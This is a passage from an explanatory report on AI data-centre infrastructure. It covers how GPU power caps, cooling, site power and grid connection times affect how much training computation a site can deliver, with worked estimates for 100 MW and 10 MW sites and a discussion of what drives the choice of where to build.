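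*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences in speed. On a B300, one type of matrix multiplication took 31.1 milliseconds with random weights and 18.9 with zeros, or 39% less. An ordinary multiplication took 21% less time with zeros but almost no less with another constant value, which a simple account based on bit flips does not predict. These timings come from a single run, and the researchers recorded neither power nor clock speed, so they treat the power limit only as a plausible cause. In a separate stress test, B300s at their power limit slowed from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell by 15%.

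A model's weights look more like random numbers than zeros, so real training gets little of this benefit. A benchmark that fills its matrices with zeros can therefore make a chip look much faster than it will be in use.

### What power caps cost in speed

*AI Application Benchmarking* provides the most useful figures for language models. It measured the training and use of Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, at a range of power caps. The last column below assumes that each chip drew its full cap, so it overstates the saving if the uncapped chip drew less than 700 W.

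| Chip and job | Cap | Speed compared with 700 W | Chip energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, training | 400 W | 82% | 30% less |
| H200, training | 400 W | 65% | 13% less |
| H100, inference | 400 W | 84% | 32% less |
| H100, inference | 300 W | 67% | 36% less |
| H100, inference | 200 W | 36% | 20% less |
| H200, inference | 400 W | 75% | 23% less |

Under a power cap, the H100 trains 18% slower but uses 43% less power, which is a good tradeoff. The same cap slows the H200 by twice as much, and the study found that the H200 trains most efficiently at 500 W. On both chips, efficiency falls again if the cap is too low, because part of the power draw does not fall with clock speed, and a slower chip draws that power for longer on each token.

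A power cap can have little effect on the speed of decode alone. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* found that capping the H100 and Intel's Gaudi 2 at 400 W did not slow decode. The 16% loss in the table probably reflects a job that also processed prompts and ran large batches, which both need more arithmetic. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) likewise finds that low power delays the first token of a reply more than later ones, so it gives more power to the chips that process prompts and less to those that generate replies.

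The loss can be abrupt, however. Luo and colleagues found that their single-user reasoning job ran equally fast under caps of 600, 500 and 400 W. At 300 W it ran 3.1 times slower, and the server used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W. When the same server handled four requests a second, 300 W was the most efficient cap they tried, although it saved only 4% compared with 400 W. A single cap would therefore not suit every job on this server.

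### More chips or faster chips

An operator short of power wants as much work as possible from each watt. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) points out that this means using as little energy as possible for each piece of work.

Under the cube law, cutting a chip's clock speed and voltage by 10% each reduces its switching power to 73% of the original, so a fixed power budget can run 37% more chips. Each chip runs at 90% of full speed, so together they deliver about 23% more computation.

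This is too optimistic, because leakage, memory and the rest of the server draw power at any clock speed. Suppose these take a share s of the power at full speed. At a relative clock speed x, each chip then needs s + (1 − s)x³ of its original power, and a fixed power budget delivers x ÷ (s + (1 − s)x³) times the original computation. The results for a 10% reduction are as follows.

| Share of power that stays fixed | Extra chips | Extra computation | Work added per extra chip, compared with a chip at full speed |
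|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 23% | 63% |
| 30% | 23% | 11% | 47% |
| 45% | 18% | 6% | 33% |

Luo and colleagues found that parts other than the GPUs used 41–45% of their server's energy, so the bottom row is realistic for a server with two GPUs. That share should be smaller in servers with more accelerators per CPU, where 30% is a reasonable guess.

An estimate for a real design is in the same range. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) estimates that running Nvidia's GB200 at 960 W instead of 1,200 W yields a gain of around 11% for the whole cluster. The cube law alone would give 16% for the same reduction in power.

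Further dimming can bring larger gains. In the formula, computation is greatest when switching power has fallen to half the fixed power. With a fixed share of 30%, this happens at about 60% of full speed and yields 33% more computation, but it takes more than twice as many chips. The voltage usually reaches its minimum before the chip slows that much, and after that a slower clock saves much less power. *The Joule Point* (2026) worked out the optimum for a 1 MW supply feeding older A100 chips that ran an image model. About 5,500 chips, at about 180 W each, served about 50% more requests than the same supply did without power caps. Adding more chips reduced the total because idle chips' power draw took up too much of the supply.

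Whether the extra chips are worth buying depends mainly on what they cost compared with power. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 a year, including its share of the server, and draws 1 kW at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour (illustrative round figures). Its electricity costs about $700 a year. With a fixed share of 30%, running it 10% slower saves about $130 of that but loses a tenth of the output that the $10,000 pays for. If more power is available near this price, the operator should buy it and run the chips at full speed. On the same assumptions, dimming reduces the total cost of computation only if power and the building that supplies it cost at least about 1.1 times as much as the chips. *AI Application Benchmarking* also warns that with expensive accelerators the lost throughput may outweigh the energy saved.

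The calculation changes if no more power is available for a year or two, because the operator's alternative to adding chips is then no extra computation at all. In the middle row of the table, each added chip does a little less than half the work of a chip at full speed, so additional computation takes about twice as many chips as usual. A company that expects to earn several times the cost of its hardware may be willing to buy them. Moderate dimming is the right choice for an operator who is short of power but can get more chips and has the space and cooling for them. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) points out that flexible deadlines also let an operator trade speed for power savings.

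An operator who cannot get more chips should set a high power limit on each one. Raising the H100's limit from 400 W to 700 W takes 75% more power and yields only 22% more training output, but there is no other way to get that output from the same chip. During decode, the operator can still cap power without losing output, as long as the cap doesn't slow the job.

Whoever sets the power limit may not be the one paying for the power. *The Joule Point* notes that a company running its own chips pays for both hardware and energy, so it has good reason to look for the best setting. A customer who rents chips at a price that doesn't depend on power use has no such reason, and the study suggests offering power-capped chips at a discount.

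Dimming makes both a site's megawatts and its chip count less reliable guides to its computing power. Suppose the official's 100 MW site could run 88,000 H100s at full speed, but the operator dims its chips by 10%, with a fixed share of 30%. The site would then hold about 109,000 chips doing the work of 98,000 at full speed. An estimate based on the site's power would be about 10% too low, and one based on its chip count about 11% too high.

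## Converting a site's megawatts into computation

The official's first estimate for the 100 MW site was scaled down from OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. That works only if a comparable site exists. She can also build the figure from its parts, which shows how much each assumption contributes to the answer:

operations = (site power ÷ PUE ÷ overhead ÷ power per accelerator) × peak speed × utilisation × time

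The part in brackets is the number of accelerators. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total power divided by its IT power, which is the power that reaches its computing equipment. The overhead is IT power divided by the power of the AI servers alone. It allows for network switches, storage and anything the operator holds in reserve. Time is in seconds.

| Input | Where to find it | Plausible values |
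|---|---|---|
| Site power | Grid applications, permits, company statements, satellite images | Often public; within a factor of about 1.4 if inferred from cooling equipment |
| PUE at peak load | Cooling design, company reports | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Overhead | Reference designs, rare disclosures by operators | 1.14 to 1.27 |
| Power per accelerator, with its share of the server | Manufacturers and analysts | About 2.1 kW for Nvidia's GB300 |
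| Peak speed | Data sheets | Exact, but different for each number format |
| Utilisation | The developer's own records | 20% to 50% of the 8-bit peak, by assumption |
| Time | The developer's own records | Weeks to months |

### Choosing the inputs

Air-quality permits list a site's backup generators, and their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Where documents are missing, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment visible from above, and it expects 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

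Companies usually publish PUE as an annual average. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. This calculation should use the PUE at peak load, because the site must be able to cool all its computers on the hottest day. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.14, based on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design. Meta's engineers report a higher figure in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. They planned only 118 MW of the 150 MW of IT power for the racks that hold the GPUs, which makes the overhead 1.27. The network that links the GPUs took 8–9% of the total, and supporting servers took another large share.

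The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, is a reasonable choice for a current system. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives each GPU a thermal design power of 1.4 kW and an "all-in" power of 2.12 kW. Epoch AI's ratios for the previous model, the GB200, imply that a server draws about 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone, which would be 2.14 kW per GPU for the GB300. The two figures agree closely if "all-in" covers only the server. If it also covers the shared network, applying a further overhead that includes the network would count it twice.

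Published peak speeds for the same GPU can differ by a factor of two. Nvidia lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second for the whole rack, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, while SemiAnalysis gives 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. Both are correct, because Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the rate by skipping zeros. Epoch AI halves such figures because most frontier training doesn't use sparsity. At 16 bits, the peak without sparsity is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU.

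The utilisation must refer to the same number format as the peak. A run that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of the 8-bit peak. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of the arithmetic but doesn't make the network faster, so a developer would find it harder to sustain 40% of the higher peak.

### Working out 100 MW and 10 MW

The table below applies the formula to a 100 MW site full of GB300s. The cautious and generous columns each assume that every uncertain input errs in the same direction, so the true answer probably lies well between the two.

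| Step | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE at peak load | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IT power | 71 MW | 77 MW | 83 MW |
| Overhead | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1 (the 2.12 kW already covers it) |
| Power for AI servers | 56 MW | 67 MW | 83 MW |
| GPUs at 2.12 kW each | 26,500 | 31,800 | 39,300 |
| Utilisation of the 8-bit peak | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Useful operations per second | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8 × 10¹⁹ |
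| Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | 44 | 18 | 12 |

The central estimate is a day longer than the official's first estimate of 17 days. Across the table, the number of GPUs varies by a factor of 1.5 and utilisation by a factor of 2.5, so better information about the software would narrow the range more than better information about the building.

Under the central assumptions, a 10 MW site has about 3,200 GPUs in 44 racks and takes 18 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and six months to reach 10²⁶. A small operator may have less efficient cooling than a hyperscaler, and with a PUE of 1.4, 10²⁵ operations would take 20 days instead of 18. Other percentages from large campuses may not apply to small sites at all. Meta's plan, for example, set aside a fixed 10 MW for "region turn-up power", which equals the small site's entire capacity.

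A quicker calculation uses 2 kW per GPU and the 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, it gives 50,000 GPUs at 100 MW and 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, or 10²⁵ in 23 days at 10 MW. The result is sensible only because two errors partly cancel. Each GPU takes up 3.1 kW of the site's power in the central column, so the shortcut overestimates the number of GPUs by over 50%, but it also assumes half the 8-bit speed for each.

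The choice of number format matters even more for Nvidia's next system. Nvidia specifies a 100 MW "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a combined 8-bit training peak of 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. The specification allows 2.5 kW per GPU, but CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud vendor's page based on pre-release figures, puts a rack of 72 GPUs at about 190 kW in its lower power setting, or 2.6 kW per GPU before cooling. Unless Nvidia's racks run below that rating, 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 MW.

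With CUDO's lower figure and the central assumptions, the site would hold about 25,600 Rubin GPUs and reach 10²⁶ operations in six and a half days at 8 bits. At 16 bits it would take 28 days, compared with 36 for the GB300. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16, so much of its advantage depends on whether developers can train at 8 bits.

### Testing the method on Abilene

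Abilene is a good test because its builder, Crusoe, has disclosed power and GPU figures. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the first building at 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 GB200 GPUs. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Dividing 147 MW by a PUE of 1.4, an overhead factor of 1.14 and 1.83 kW per GB200 gives 50,300 GPUs, almost exactly the reported number. Using the central PUE of 1.3 instead gives 54,000, which is 8% too high. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took its overheads from the reference design of the same Nvidia system.

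For Meta's cluster, which has 150 MW of IT power, the same inputs predict about 72,000 GB200s, but Meta installed about 83,000. Most of the difference comes from Meta's decision to run its chips below full power. Its engineers calculated that 74,000 would fit at the full 1,200 W each and 86,000 at 960 W, and limits such as the number of ports on the network switches then reduced the total slightly. So if the official knows a site's IT power and the type of chip, she can hope to estimate the number of chips to within 10–15%, but her estimate of how long a training run would take will be much less certain.

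The finished campus is far larger than her site. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that all eight buildings were running, with 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the campus could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 34 hours.

### Carrying heat out of the racks

A building with enough megawatts may still be unable to use them if it can't cool the racks. An ordinary data centre uses about 10 kW per rack, according to Epoch AI. A GB200 NVL72 rack uses over 100 kW in a cabinet just over two metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre. CUDO Compute puts Rubin racks at 190 to 230 kW.

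Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a separate water circuit, which carries it outdoors. Some sites use cooling towers, where evaporating water removes the heat. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are large refrigerators with fans. These chillers consume much less water but tend to need more electricity.

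Some older buildings can still house current AI hardware. Meta put its GB200s in air-cooled data centres that had no central supply of cooling liquid. Its engineers split each set of 72 GPUs between two racks and placed two extra cabinets beside each rack to cool the liquid with air. This takes up six cabinets instead of the single rack in Nvidia's design, but the extra cooling adds only about 3% to the servers' power use. Low rack density therefore means that a site needs more floor space and equipment, but it doesn't prove that the building can't hold current accelerators.

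The power needed for cooling depends on climate. Cold regions can cool mostly with outside air, while hot and humid ones need chillers. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate PUE hour by hour from local weather. They size the power supply for the maximum computing load during an almost worst-case hour for cooling, then add a 5% reserve. For 100,000 H100s, this comes to about 131 MW. Cooling can still take more power than careful planners allow for, as it briefly did at Meta's site in the summer of 2025.

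Newer chips may make climate less important. The Rubin rack accepts cooling water at 45 °C, according to Glenn Lockwood's technical notes. Outdoor air is cooler than that nearly everywhere, so an operator should be able to cool the water with less refrigeration. The cost of a warm climate is already small compared with the value of the computation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents a financial model of a 100 MW site with GB200s, in which the loss from climate is $60 million out of a lifetime value of about $10 billion.

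### Fitting more racks to the same supply

The parts of a rack rarely all draw their maximum power at once. One of Meta's racks, with 36 GPUs, would need 72 kW if every part did, but Meta's engineers planned for 49 kW. Operators can therefore connect equipment whose combined ratings exceed the supply, a practice called power oversubscription. Meta's plan relied on 8% more IT power than the nominal 150 MW.

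Oversubscription is safe for short periods because circuit breakers react slowly to small overloads. A panel that feeds a group of racks can run 10% over its capacity for 17 minutes, but at 40% over it trips within a minute. Meta's Dimmer program averages the load over seven seconds and starts to lower the GPUs' power limits when a panel or switchboard reaches 97% of its capacity. It spreads the reduction as evenly as it can because one slow GPU holds up all the others during training.

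Power can also go unused because the load is uneven. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards, each feeding its own mix of GPU racks, network equipment and other servers. On average, each had about 160 kW to spare out of 3 MW, but 13% had less than 50 kW. A large training job can run only as fast as the most heavily loaded switchboard allows. Moving GPU racks to even out the load would mean re-laying much of the optical fibre. Meta's engineers estimate that the imbalance leaves 5–10% of the power unused, about as much as oversubscription gains.

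### Smoothing the swings of a training run

The chain treats a site's load as steady, but a training run can make it rise and fall sharply every second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why. In each step of training, every GPU first works on its own share of the data and draws close to its full power. All the GPUs must then exchange results before any can begin the next step, and their power can fall almost to the idle level while they wait. Saving a copy of the model to storage causes similar dips.

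The swings add up because thousands of GPUs pause together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses the example of an H100 that alternates between 700 W and about 100 W. Including power-supply losses, the demand on the grid swings by 667 W per GPU, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 of them. By Newkirk and colleagues' ratio, a 100 MW site can power about 76,000 H100s, so its load could swing by about 50 MW.

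Power plants can't follow changes this fast. Nvidia says generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase. A greater danger is resonance, in which a small push repeated at the right rhythm builds up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues measured power swings mainly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, which overlaps with the natural frequencies of long transmission lines and neighbouring generators. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 MW from a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that lasted until operators took the unit out of service. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues note that the synchronised load from a large training job could be much larger than 200 MW.

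Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies, each with a cost:

- Software can give the GPUs extra multiplications whenever the real work pauses. Their version slowed training by less than 5%, but the extra work wastes energy.
- The GB200 can hold its own power above a chosen floor and limit how quickly it rises or falls. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of thermal design power, this used 10.5% more energy.
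- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the heavy work. This wastes little energy and can even reduce peak demand, but the equipment is expensive and takes up space.

The GB200's built-in power-smoothing feature can't reduce the swing in a GPU's power draw below about 20% of its rated power, so a 100 MW job would break a utility's rule that the load vary by no more than 10 MW. One recommendation is to combine storage in the racks with controls on the GPUs. Meta chose software that runs all the time and can add up to 800 W of load per GPU. It removed the power pulses on a region-scale training cluster and slowed training by less than 3%.

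Smoothing a site's power draw therefore hardly changes the computation it can deliver, but makes its electricity use a worse guide to that computation, because some of the power doesn't go to useful computation. It could also hide the regular swings in power that might let an outsider recognise a training run.

### Common ways to get the answer wrong

Companies announce a campus's planned capacity, which can be mistaken for the capacity already running. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed Abilene's projected capacity as 1.2 GW and its current capacity as 0.3 GW. Using the projected figure in the formula would have overestimated the site's current computation by a factor of four.

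Satellite images reduce this error but don't remove it. Epoch AI had counted the third and fourth buildings as operating from 1 April. After Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was running, Epoch AI moved the date to late May, in a change its *Changelog* records on 22 April. That date may also have been too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a June press release from Crusoe as evidence that the two buildings still weren't online. Oracle settled the question in September, when it said that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to the customer.

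Another mistake is to confuse a site's power capacity with the power it actually draws. Newkirk and colleagues put the average draw of servers in a long training run at 70–80% of their rated maximum. If the official learns from electricity bills that a site averages 70 MW, she should not enter that as its capacity, since the site may well have equipment for 100 MW. She also should not reduce a known capacity of 100 MW to 75 MW before applying 40% utilisation, because the chips do the same useful work whether or not they draw their full rating, and the utilisation figure already allows for the time they spend waiting.

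Meters can mislead her too. Meta's engineers found that the readings from the power supplies in their racks were consistently too high.

Counting PUE twice is an especially easy mistake because power figures are often published without specifying whether they cover only IT equipment or the whole site. The "current power" in Epoch AI's database is IT power, which already excludes cooling. If the official divided Abilene's 824 MW by a PUE of 1.4, she would get 589 MW and underestimate the site's computation by 29%. Oracle's 200 MW was also IT power, and Epoch AI put the total for the same buildings at about 300 MW.

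Chip names cause similar confusion. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" with two GPUs, so an NVL72 rack contains 36 GB200s. But Epoch AI finds that people who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A reader who takes the name literally would count 100,000 GPUs, twice the intended number.

Finally, Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that companies may in future receive chips before they have the power to run them. Operators usually take delivery near the end of construction because chips are the most expensive part of the site. But longer contracts could fix delivery dates years ahead, and the chips might then sit in warehouses if the power came late.

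Chips can arrive at a site months before they are all running, even when power is available. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, but Epoch AI dates the full operation of the first building to late September. The gap probably reflects the time needed to install and test tens of thousands of GPUs rather than a shortage of electricity, since the site already had a 200 MW substation that Epoch AI considers sufficient for the first two buildings.

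An official who knows both the number of chips delivered and the power available should calculate how many chips that power could run, then use the smaller of that number and the number delivered. If 50,000 GB300s arrived at a 100 MW site, about 18,000 of them would be left without power under the central assumptions, unless the operator ran the others at lower power.

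## Choosing where to build an AI data centre

A company that wants to build the 100 MW site can usually choose among several states or countries. These differ in electricity prices, taxes and climate, but builders tend to care most about time to power, which is the wait from project approval until the data centre has electricity and its chips are running.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW site for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and used it to estimate the cost of that wait. They projected the site's costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They added an estimate of the business's value afterwards and discounted future money at 6% a year after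 inflation. On these assumptions the American site is worth about $10 billion. They then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change at the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
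| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Electricity at 25% above the present price | $110 million |
| A hotter climate than Finland's | $60 million |

Cheap electricity gives a location only a modest advantage because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue under the baseline assumptions. Cheap land or labour doesn't help much either, because chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost of current data centres and cost much the same everywhere.

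### Why a year's delay costs half a billion dollars

Most of the $543 million comes from discounting. A one-year delay pushes all future income and spending back by a year, and at a 6% discount rate, a dollar next year is worth about 94 cents today. This cuts the project's value by 5.7%, or about $570 million. The model's figure differs a little, probably because it discounts by whole years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results uneven, which is why a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a one-year delay.

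The cost of delay therefore depends on how much the site earns. In the model, a GB200 GPU initially rents for $10 an hour, and customers pay for 70% of the hours. (This 70% is a share of time, unlike the 40% of peak arithmetic assumed for training runs.) By the previous section's method, 100 MW can power about 37,000 of these GPUs, which would bring in about $190 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a similar figure of nearly $200 million, which they note could fall to tens of millions as the chips age.

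The value of the site is sensitive to this income. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the value by about 8.5%. By the same ratio, revenue 11% below the baseline would lower it by 19%, and a year's delay would then cost no more than a doubling of electricity prices. Such a shortfall is plausible because the $10 rent is close to the $10.50 that the cloud company CoreWeave charged for hourly use in May 2026, and large customers with contracts of several years usually pay less. But a doubling of electricity prices is a big change, and even a three-month delay costs more than a more ordinary rise of 25%.

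Price matters more in comparisons between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put British industrial electricity at about three times the American price. If the cost rises linearly with the electricity price, tripling the American price would cost about $880 million. They estimate that a British site takes ten months longer than an American one, which would cost around $500 million. So expensive power is probably a bigger handicap for Britain than slow connections, although the paper concludes that time generally matters most.

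The same check weakens their explanation of the UAE's lead. The UAE site is worth 3.5% more than the American one, which they attribute largely to speed. But it starts only two months sooner, which adds little more than 1% to its value. The rest must come from taxes or other costs.

The model may also understate the losses from delay. It assumes that the builder buys chips when the site is ready. If 37,000 GPUs had already arrived and sat idle for a year, the owner would lose more than $2 billion in rent at the starting price. A developer that uses its own chips would also lose a year of training better models, and rental prices may not reflect the value of that year in a close race.

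### Waiting for the grid

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site on grid power takes 30 months to get its first chips running and another year to fill up. They started from 20 projects in Epoch AI's database, in which grid-powered sites took 25 months on average. They raised that figure because queues have grown since the earliest projects and because Epoch AI may have chosen unusually large and fast ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that even among such projects, times from the start of construction to 1 GW range from one year to 3.6 years.

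Much of the wait is for equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. New power plants take even longer. For American plants above 20 MW in 2024, the median wait was 30 months for approval to connect and another 35 months before commercial operation.

Speculative applications make the queues longer. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had more than 225 GW of large projects in its connection process in December 2025 (ERCOT, 2025). *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 474 GW by August 2026. The record for peak demand on that grid was 91 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said that much of this load would never materialise. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went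 To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) notes that Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.

Deposits can discourage such applications. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts the security for a place in ERCOT's first joint study of large projects at $50,000 per megawatt. The developer of the 100 MW site would have to put up $5 million, which is less than a day's revenue under Carnegie's assumptions and so a minor expense for a serious builder. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay.

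### Generating power on site

A builder can avoid most of the grid queue by putting gas turbines or engines beside the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this cuts the wait in the United States from 30 months to 18. The year saved is worth about $543 million. On-site power usually costs more per kilowatt-hour, but even doubling the price of power for the site's entire life would cost less than that. Most builders also intend to switch to the grid when they can, so they pay the higher price for only a few years.

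The builder must also get the turbines. Large turbines, of about 50 MW or more, now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. A builder who orders them today may therefore save little time. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take only three or four months to arrive but cost much more.

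Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has used this approach most aggressively. It powered up Colossus 1 in Memphis in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. xAI had sought permits for 15 turbines there, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. The site later connected to the grid, and Cleanview believes its grid supply has reached 300 MW.

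For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports that opposition had been growing in Tennessee, and that Mississippi let the company run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests only that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. *Musk’s xAI Approved for 41 Natural gas Turbines in Mississippi* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that xAI obtained approval in March 2026 for 41 turbines with a total capacity of up to 1.2 GW. The turbines will also supply a third data centre in Mississippi.

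Stargate Abilene shows that a builder with a permit can move quickly. The project received its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the time to first operation as 13 months in one passage and 16 in another, both well below the American average.

The main risk of on-site power is local opposition, because turbines emit nitrogen oxides as well as carbon dioxide. Reliability is also a risk, since a site without a grid connection needs spare generators and often batteries to cover breakdowns. Providing this backup becomes harder at gigawatt scale. A 100 MW site is well within the range where on-site power works, and a 10 MW site should be able to use the smaller turbines that are still fairly easy to buy.

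### Accepting cuts at peak demand

Grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year. If a data centre agrees to use less power in those hours, the utility may be able to connect it before building new lines or power plants. Epoch AI describes agreements in which data centres make large reductions during 1–5% of the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 GW of data centres if those data centres cut their grid demand 1% of the time.

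Their model gives a rough estimate of this cost. If the 100 MW site shuts down completely for 1% of every year, or about 88 hours, and loses that share of its revenue, its value falls by 1.7%, or about $170 million. Starting a year earlier is worth much more than that. At 5% of the year, the loss is about $850 million, nearly as much as an 18-month delay costs. If the agreement saves one year of waiting, it is worthwhile only when shutdowns take up less than about 3% of the year.

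A site can lose much less output by slowing its chips than by shutting down. As an earlier section explained, an H100 limited to 400 W instead of 700 W keeps 82% of its training speed. Chips held to that limit for 5% of the year would lose only about 0.9% of their annual output, which would lower the site's value by around $150 million. Batteries can cover short power cuts without loss of computation, and companies with several sites can move some work elsewhere.

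Some power cuts are compulsory in Texas, where a 2025 law lets the grid operator disconnect large new data centres in an emergency. O'Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, traces the law to the winter storm of 2021, in which more than 200 people died. Emergencies on that scale are rare, so the builder's expected loss is probably small. But a cut without warning could interrupt a long training run, and the developer would lose any work done since it last saved the model.

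### Building abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the average time to first operation, across grid and on-site power, is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years. They have only low to moderate confidence in the figures outside the United States, and the UAE figure depends heavily on one unfinished project. Epoch AI expects the first 1.4 GW phase of Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI, to be complete by January 2028.

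The published timelines leave out early land and planning work, which can take years. The data centre company Colt began operating a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. A 720 MW project in Northumberland, in northern England, is expected to open in 2030 and be finished in 2036.

Governments can offer financial incentives to make up for slow approvals. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers abroad, which could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. That would offset about a year's delay, but at a high cost to the Indian treasury. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments would do better to speed up approvals.

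War has made the Gulf a riskier place to build. The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran disrupted Emirati ports, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, the cost of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war that delays construction by six months and adds annual insurance premiums equal to 0.5% of the upfront cost. In that scenario, the UAE is 1.7% behind the United States. In a prolonged war, with a year's delay and twice the premium, it is 7.8% behind and in sixth place. They consider these estimates highly uncertain. A builder using American chips at a foreign site may also need an export licence, which can add to the wait.

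### Why distance from users rarely matters

Sending an answer from a remote data centre takes little time compared with generating it. Epoch AI gives the example of a data centre in Texas. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so they take 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 km to New York and 50 milliseconds to cover the 10,000 km to Tokyo. A model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Sending the question from Tokyo and the answer back therefore adds only about 1% to the user's wait.

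Real cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays, but doubling or tripling the travel time would hardly change the result. Training is even less sensitive, since no user is waiting for an answer. (Chips that train one model together do need fast links to one another, which is a separate problem.)

Epoch AI names autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games as exceptions. A signal takes a tenth of a second to make the round trip between Texas and Tokyo. In that time, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly three metres, and a game running at 60 frames a second shows six frames. Agents that carry out long tasks may be a partial exception. If an agent takes 200 steps and each needs this round trip, the delay totals 20 seconds, which is noticeable but rarely important in a task that takes many minutes.

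Laws on where data is kept can restrict a data centre's location more than the need for fast responses does. Some governments require certain data to stay in the country, so a hospital or ministry subject to such a rule can't use a data centre abroad, even one that responds fast enough.

### Where the largest sites stand

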